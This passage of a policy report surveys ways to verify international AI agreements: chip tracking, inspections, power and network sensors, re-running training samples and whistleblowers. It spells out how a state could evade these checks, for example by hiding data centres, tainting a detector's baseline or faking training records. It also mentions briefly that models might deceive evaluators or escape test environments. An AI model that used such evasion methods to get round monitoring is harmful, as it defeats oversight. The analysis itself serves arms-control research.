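- No large group of chips was left out of the declarations.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to check. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a dangerous use that needed few chips could escape most of their methods.

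The table summarises the main methods.

| Method | What it can confirm | Access it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and tracking | No large group of chips is missing | Sales records, samples of chips, replies from chips | Tracking software in commercial use |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips are where the owner says | Entry to buildings | Possible now, if the host agrees |
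| Network recorders | Declared work is accurate, with no other large jobs | Devices on the cables between computers | Designs |
| Power sensors | No other large jobs | Sensors on chips or racks | Tested on single chips |
| On-chip security features | Potentially all four points | Trusted chips and software | On sale, but probably not secure against states |
| Re-running samples | Declared work is accurate | Models, data and code, in a secure facility | Needs better tests and a shared facility |
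| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially all four points | Staff | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |

### Counting the chips

Owners of AI chips would declare how many they have, where the chips are and what they are used for. Inspectors could then track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because buildings can be hidden and several small sites may be able to train one model together.

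Chips already sold are harder to count than new ones. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, would ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. If the first inventory missed some sold chips, checks on new chips would not find them.

Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing its reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, as a monitoring station signs its data. If someone extracted the key, a different device could answer while the chip was elsewhere.

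*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says this method is the most robust way to verify locations when combined with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also says the method should be affordable but has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already report the location of the company's chips. At first, data centres could decline to use it. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot switch chips off. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use the software outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000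 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

This is the largest working system described here, but it covers a small part of the world's AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no deadline and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, since customers can rent it from another country.

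The Chip Security Act, which may soon become law, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. The House committee's version, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It allows several methods, including periodic on-site audits, so the law would not necessarily lead to remote location checks.

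In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

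All these measures are meant to stop smuggling, especially to China. A US-China agreement would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips that Chinese companies make. Even so, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export controls could be useful for testing methods for a later agreement.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could count chips, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes equipment. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately and that access to buildings can often make up for missing technology.

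The main weakness of inspections is that inspectors can visit only places they know about. They may spot a large site in satellite images, but a state could put a data centre underground or spread its chips over many ordinary buildings. If visits are predictable, the operator can also move chips beforehand. Even if inspectors count every chip correctly, they won't know what the chips are computing.

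### Recording network traffic and power use

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data. A device on the cables could record a random sample of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. To protect secrets, the device could store only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data. If the operator later showed inspectors altered data, the fingerprint would not match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device, but gives only a schematic design.

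Recording all the traffic between individual chips would be much harder. Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware surrounding the chips. Inspectors could not use encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of limiting the traffic instead of reading it. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to users, but not to exchange the updates needed for a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to make sure nobody added another cable.

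Power sensors are easier to attach. For the November 2026 preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

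The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

A dishonest operator could also run some training while inspectors record the permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used for this purpose, the software completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms on permitted work, which might have alerted inspectors to the problem. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and the model had only 168 million parameters. The experiment therefore shows that the signal exists, but not that inspectors could still detect it if a determined state tried to disguise it.

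### Security features on the chips

A chip can report on its own work more precisely than an outside sensor can. Secure boot ensures that the chip starts only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every large job. Confidential computing lets a chip process data without revealing it to the people involved. Inspectors could then test a secret model and learn only whether it passed.

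Some of this already works. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. But the partners in a pilot want it to succeed, while a state breaking an agreement would try to break the chip's security. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and manufacturers can't always repair a flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is about 38 times the test-ban commission's total budget from 1997 to 2025.

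### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run:

1. The operator regularly saves the model during training, along with the data and code, and gives inspectors digital fingerprints of these files.
2. The inspectors choose random segments of the run.
3. The operator brings the files for those segments to a facility that both sides trust.
4. Computers there repeat the calculations and compare the results with the saved versions.

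Suppose an operator has falsified 5 per cent of the segments. If inspectors re-run 60 segments chosen at random and can always recognise a false one, the chance that they find none is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. For a run divided into 1,000 segments, they would repeat only 6 per cent of the work.

Inspectors might not recognise every false segment, because honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results and researchers have found ways to fake records of training that never happened. Inspectors also cannot find undeclared jobs by re-running declared ones.

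The facility would need two kinds of protection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, while the other side controls what leaves the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, and lists a realistic plan for one as research still to be done.

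### Asking the people who do the work

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview staff, and a whistleblower programme could reward and protect those who report violations.

If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government hiding a violation would therefore try to keep the group small and loyal, and AI systems could make that easier by doing more of the engineering.

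Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have precedents in other fields. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval. Such a programme would be much harder to run in a country whose government was breaking the agreement and could punish whistleblowers.

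### An example: a limit on training

Suppose an agreement limits training for each model to 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the limit is about 69 million chip-hours.

A state declares a data centre with 50,000 chips. Over 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, these chips provide 100 million chip-hours. The state says it used half of them to train a model and half to answer users' questions. To check this, inspectors would need:

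- an inventory of the chips, with their models and speeds;
- a log of the jobs that each chip ran;
- the size of the model and the amount of training data;
- saved versions of the model, with the data and code, for re-running samples;
- power or network records for the chips that were answering questions.

A second estimate of the training computation comes from the model's size and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on. Training a common language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 24 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.4 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches 50 million chip-hours.

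The declared run is about 19 million chip-hours below the limit, so inspectors have to confirm that at least 31 million of the other 50 million chip-hours did not go into training the same model. They also need to know how fast the chips are, just as seismologists need to know the rock type to calculate an explosion's yield. If the chips ran 50 per cent faster than declared, 50 million chip-hours would exceed the limit.

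Suppose the state copies the finished model to an undeclared data centre with 15,000 chips and trains it there for another 2,000 hours. This adds 30 million chip-hours and brings the true total to 80 million, 15 per cent over the limit, even if every record from the declared site is accurate.

If the country has two million AI chips, the hidden chips are only 0.75 per cent of the total, so an inventory that is 99 per cent complete could miss the whole site. Small errors at declared sites matter too. Five per cent of the work two million chips can do in 2,000 hours is 200 million chip-hours, almost three times the limit. A higher limit would be easier to verify, but it would also permit more powerful models.

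### How long would it take?

The three main reports on AI verification give different estimates. Scher and Thiergart published their survey in November 2024 and posted it on a preprint server in June 2025. The other two came out in July 2025.

| Report | What could start soon | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, immediately | Under two years to design and test one secure device for existing chips, before fitting it; years of research for most other methods |
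| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chips, perhaps after several months of focused work | Several years for new features on chips; a few years for a system covering data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistleblower programmes, with little preparation | No date for technical methods, which states could probably evade without much more research |

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about devices outside the chips. They may be right that a simple device takes months to design and build, but they concede that the cost and time of installing network recorders at scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues point out that precise checks may need a sensor or recorder for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean millions of devices.

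The reports also disagree about existing security features. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could be introduced quickly because some leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Attackers have a long record of breaking hardware protections, which supports the more cautious view.

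Scher and Thiergart are the most confident about human sources, and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on human sources alone. Baker and colleagues treat interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence as three of six layers of verification, alongside chip features, network recorders and power sensors. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. But they say it is unclear how effective the three human layers would be, so the six layers should not count as equally good safeguards.

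Scher and Miles Brundage, a co-author of Baker's report, also contributed to the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, so agreement between the reports is not fully independent confirmation. The reports' estimates are also judgements about technology that mostly did not exist at the time of writing, and they assume that governments make a serious effort.

The test-ban network was once expected to take three years to build but is still incomplete, mostly for political reasons. AI verification would need far more access to sensitive sites, so an estimate that a device could be built in several months is little help in predicting how long it would take to get it into another country's data centres.

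## Should AI verification be built before there is an agreement to verify?

If governments wait for an agreement before they start building verification tools, they may have no way to check compliance for years. Scher and Thiergart think work has to begin early on secure processors that attach to existing AI chips, data centres that rival states both trust, systems for tracking chips, chips that can run a model but not train one, and better protection against model theft. They add that governments could use many of the same tools for domestic rules, so some of the work would be useful even without an international agreement.

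Political interest can grow much faster than equipment can be built. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. An AI disaster or near miss might do the same, and governments would then have to work with whatever tools already existed. The test-ban negotiators were lucky that seismologists had begun their large joint trials ten years before the talks opened.

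Good verification tools would also make an agreement easier to accept. David (in Somerville), a blogger who claims no expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that if inspectors can't tell training from other work, a pause in training probably means shutting data centres down. With verification tools, the data centres could run again for permitted uses. The argument also applies to existing rules. Baker and colleagues note that American controls on chip exports cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If the United States could verify how customers use the chips, it could narrow the controls and American companies could sell more.

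It is less clear that making agreements easier to verify leads to more agreements. Better monitoring answered some American senators' objections to the test ban, but the Senate never voted on it again. The blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, reports no clear consensus on how much tested, ready-to-use verification tools would change governments' decisions about AI.

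The third argument is about trust. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, wants experts from rival countries to test verification tools together "before treaty positions harden". In *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), he cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. He calls the group an imperfect model because its work took two decades and it could rely on existing arms-control institutions.

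### Who wants to start now

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the request and compares the tools with those that made nuclear agreements possible. The signatories have an interest in the result, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while an international agreement would also slow its foreign rivals.

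Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded more cautiously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not certain that pacing AI development would do more good than harm. They still recommend speeding up work on verification, because without preparation, a government that later decided to pace development would have no good way to do it.

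Someone with doubts can reach this conclusion through a rough calculation. The test-ban commission's budgets have averaged about $108 million a year. Ten years of AI verification work at that rate would cost about $1.1 billion. If the work had a one in 20 chance of making an agreement possible, it would be worth the money as long as the agreement was worth more than about $22 billion. The calculation assumes that the tools do no harm if nobody signs an agreement, which critics dispute.

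Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. This could make joint technical work harder, because Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether an American proposal to track chips is meant to verify an agreement or to enforce export controls.

Some Chinese researchers support verification too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong wants third parties to run repeatable safety tests and developers to keep records that reveal tampering. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of 12 Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will require more testing and talks with governments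 and industry.

### From test-ban institutions to AI

The table matches the main parts of the test-ban system with possible AI counterparts.

| Test-ban institution | AI counterpart | Who could run it | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | A standing technical group with a mandate from governments | The United States and China, or a wider group of states | Unofficial papers by Chinese and Western researchers |
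| Joint trials | Exercises in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it | Government AI institutes, with companies and independent scientists | Small pilots between willing partners |
| Preparatory Commission | An interim secretariat that tests equipment and keeps chip records | States that agree to create it | None known |
| Assessed contributions | A shared budget | The same states | None known |
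| Data for all signatories | Findings on compliance, without companies' secrets | The interim secretariat | A planned US–China channel for reporting serious incidents |

An expert group would be the easiest of these to set up, since it needs a mandate and people but no treaty. Daley suggests starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. He would include government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, hardware security experts and independent scientists. This group is much more varied than the seismologists in Geneva, and some members compete with each other. Government scientists could bring their institutions' data to Geneva, but an engineer from an AI company may need the employer's permission to discuss how its data centres work.

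Seismologists could practise on about 50 earthquakes a day, but hidden training runs have no natural equivalent, so joint trials of AI verification would have to stage them. Daley wants such trials to measure what a system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. To make the results harder to dispute, he proposes that the parties agree beforehand which methods of cheating to test, disclose who paid for the tests, and have others repeat them. A trusted panel could keep the sensitive methods secret and publish only the conclusions, with their uncertainty.

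The trials would probably also uncover ordinary failures. In the first large seismic test, about a quarter of the data messages didn't arrive on the first attempt, mostly for organisational reasons. In a data centre, the equivalents might be a mislabelled cable, a sensor that nobody restarted after a power cut, or a job log in the wrong format. If inspectors first encountered such problems while verifying a real agreement, they could mistake any of them for cheating.

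An interim commission is harder to copy. The test-ban commission's members are the states that signed the treaty, and its task comes from the treaty's list of stations. An AI commission created before an agreement would have no signatories and no such list, so states would have to found it separately and decide what it should prepare for. Daley describes a secretariat that, under an agreement, might receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. Before an agreement, it could do this only at sites whose owners and governments volunteered.

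Money is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI security institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the US military's research agency, could fund the early research. But other countries may not trust the equipment if one country pays for all of it. A shared budget like the test-ban commission's would avoid this, and the few states with most of the chips could pay most of it.

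The open data are the hardest part to copy. Every test-ban signatory can download a station's raw recordings and disagree with the analysts in Vienna. The equivalent for AI would be the training data, the code and the model, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Dong points out that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. A state could then check the proof, but could not search the evidence for anything the designers had not anticipated. States without their own AI experts would depend more on the secretariat's conclusions than they do on those of the analysts in Vienna.

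### Checking from the inside

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civilian nuclear material may be a better comparison than the test-ban network, because AI work has to be checked mostly on site. Those inspections have worked well for declared material but less well for undeclared activity, especially where a government denied inspectors access to a suspicious site. AI verification would have the same weakness with hidden data centres.

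Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see a more basic difference between nuclear and AI verification. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

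This difference matters more for some rules than others. A limit on the amount of training could be checked through physical signs, such as power use and traffic between chips, and two governments could test the same sensor and compare readings. A rule that a model must be safe could not be checked this way. Building verification early therefore makes most sense for rules about chips and computation, even if those are not the rules governments care about most.

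Private ownership adds another difficulty, because companies own most of the large data centres and the models in them, whereas host states own the test-ban stations. A government would have to pass laws requiring its companies to cooperate, then show other governments that it was enforcing them. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud companies, chip makers and intelligence agencies would each have different secrets to protect. But companies may want some of the equipment anyway. Baker and colleagues say some of the security features that could support verification are already common in AI chips because they protect customers against hackers. Earthquake research and tsunami warnings gave governments a similar reason to support the test-ban stations.

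### How soon would the tools be out of date?

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground the same way it did in 1957, so a good seismic station can be useful for decades. AI changes much faster. In the previous section's example, the largest permitted training run needed about 69 million chip-hours, and the hidden site could supply 30 million in 12 weeks.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, training a model as capable as the largest permitted one would take an eighth as much computation, or about 8.6 million chip-hours. The hidden site could then train three such models in the same 12 weeks with the same chips. Inspectors would have to find much smaller sites, or governments would have to lower the limit.

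Training may also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Daley notes that some models become more capable when they use more computation on each answer, without any new training. He still thinks large training runs are reasonable to monitor for now, because they need many chips, a lot of power and a long time, and can be noticed before anyone uses the finished model. But he wants short development cycles, with regular changes to what inspectors monitor.

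This weakens the case for installing a large fixed network now, but not the case for early research. Some things would probably stay useful longer than a particular sensor, including procedures for entering buildings, ways to seal a camera, rules for handling evidence, and people in several countries who have worked together. An AI agreement could avoid the test ban's problem of a frozen station list by letting an interim body change the technical details from the beginning.

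### Does the expert-group model work elsewhere?

Two proposals in other fields give some idea of how well the test-ban approach would transfer. VERTIC studied the Group of Scientific Experts in 2017 to explore whether a similar group could prepare for the verification of nuclear disarmament. An important similarity to AI verification is that inspectors would need to confirm that a warhead is real, or has been dismantled, without learning how it works.

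The other proposal concerns solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the particles' cooling effect and marking each batch with chemical tags so that states could identify who released it. They treat the test-ban network as the closest model for this monitoring system, though their proposal does not depend on copying the expert group. They want states to test the measurements in small trials first, then rehearse the rules with more countries, including exercises in which one participant deliberately exceeds its limit by an announced amount.

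Such exercises would suit AI verification well. The rest of the proposal applies less well to AI, because particles in the upper atmosphere spread around the world and any state with the right aircraft or balloons could sample them. In this respect they resemble a nuclear explosion more than a data centre. Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust Labs, which studies engineered particles for this purpose, so they have an interest in making the technology look governable.

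Yahav and colleagues also argue that measurement has often come before rules. The United States and the Soviet Union built satellites to spy on each other and later protected their use for verification in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Shipping authorities required ships to carry transponders to avoid collisions, and governments now use the same signals to catch illegal fishing, although some crews switch their transponders off. These are good examples, but Yahav and colleagues don't claim to survey every case, and measuring systems that never led to an agreement would be easy to overlook. They also cite the test ban as a warning that good monitoring alone may not produce a binding treaty.

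Both proposals show that people working on other hard problems find the test-ban model attractive, but they are much weaker evidence that it works outside seismology. The disarmament group would be the more useful test for AI, because its members would have to protect secrets while working together.

### The case against

One objection is that governments could build tools for the wrong rules. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and governments can cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. Baker and colleagues found that much of the verification is the same whatever the rule, so the same tools could serve many agreements. That partly answers the objection, but they also acknowledge that a rule can be verifiable without solving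 the problem it was meant to solve. Once governments have paid for equipment that counts computation, they may prefer rules about computation even if better ones exist.

Daley's example of an agreement avoids part of this objection because it would not cap anyone's AI. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, so each would have warning of what the other was doing. This seems easier to accept than a cap, but it still needs inventories, records and some access to data centres.

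#### Spying through the monitors

Governments are likely to worry most about revealing secrets. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Even a series of simple reports that a data centre has obeyed the rules could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can store these reports and might learn more by analysing them years later with better AI.

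Daley thinks this could create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home and abroad use that doubt to demand closer checks, which makes the government more afraid of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because it helps spies interpret the same data that it helps inspectors search for violations.

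His remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can see exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown ways to measure and reduce leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a whole system that a hostile state is trying to exploit. This objection is serious, but it is also a reason to experiment early, because governments can study leaks more safely with artificial models and old data than with their most valuable systems during a crisis.

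#### Power and surveillance

Equipment that can show what a chip is doing could also help a government watch its citizens or control its companies. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They would monitor only very large collections of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Fist and colleagues likewise want to avoid a regulatory body that a few companies could capture.

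Limiting the scope to thousands of chips would protect most ordinary users, but that limit would depend on law, and the equipment might be able to do much more. If companies install the equipment before governments agree on limits, whichever government controls it could set the first rules for its use. This is a stronger argument against early installation than against early research. Developers could also leave out functions that verification doesn't need, such as a way to switch chips off remotely.

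#### False confidence

Poor tools could be worse than none if governments trust them too much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is secretly breaking an agreement, and its inspectors find nothing. If their methods catch 90 per cent of violations, the chance of cheating falls to about 2 per cent. If they catch only 30 per cent, it falls to about 15 per cent. A government that believed its methods caught 90 per cent when they caught 30 would underestimate the chance of cheating by a factor of about six, and might slow its own work or become less vigilant.

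The best protection is to find out the real detection rate, which requires trials in which skilled people try hard to cheat. Test-ban monitoring had an advantage because North Korea's six nuclear explosions tested the network publicly, in ways its staff had not planned. AI verification would have to rely much more on exercises, and a state planning to cheat might know tricks that the testers don't.

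#### A substitute for an agreement

Building verification early could also make a binding agreement seem less necessary. Free access to the test-ban data may have had this effect in the United States, although the evidence is weak. Voluntary AI monitoring might let governments say they were dealing with the problem while avoiding any limits. But no binding agreement is close, so the alternative today is mostly no monitoring. Unlike the test-ban commission, a future interim body could reserve some benefits for states that accept binding rules, to keep up pressure for a binding agreement.

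None of these replies helps if one side doesn't want restraint. Daley thinks a large enough lead in AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage. The leader would then have little reason to warn anyone, and better sensors would not change that.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to verify anything. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks were one of the main results of the May 2026 Beijing summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. They are closer to Cold War hotlines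 and notifications than to arms control.

Even a hotline would require some new arrangements. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first need to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do this. Those staff could be the start of a joint expert group, though nobody appears to have given them that task.

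In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each side would probably struggle to check whether the other was keeping this promise, because it concerns how officers use software inside secret military systems.

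Events that same week showed how little room there was for further agreement. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Trump said in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, and that the two governments had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, VOA reported.

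Companies have gone somewhat further at home. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories while a model is in development. They would have the same access as employees, so they could test whether the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, according to the Associated Press.

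China's rules, by contrast, let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services that companies offer to the public, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express article by Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology. Chinese guidance also lists the risk that models might deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. But no outside evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory during training.

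Embedded evaluators could test much of what international verification needs, such as how much access is enough and how to protect a company's secrets. Their reports would initially be useful mainly to the companies and government that trust them. A report from an evaluator invited in by an American company would be weak evidence for Beijing, as would a Chinese regulator's report for Washington. If the two governments wanted to rely on such reports, they could begin by letting evaluators from both countries examine the same unimportant model and compare their findings.
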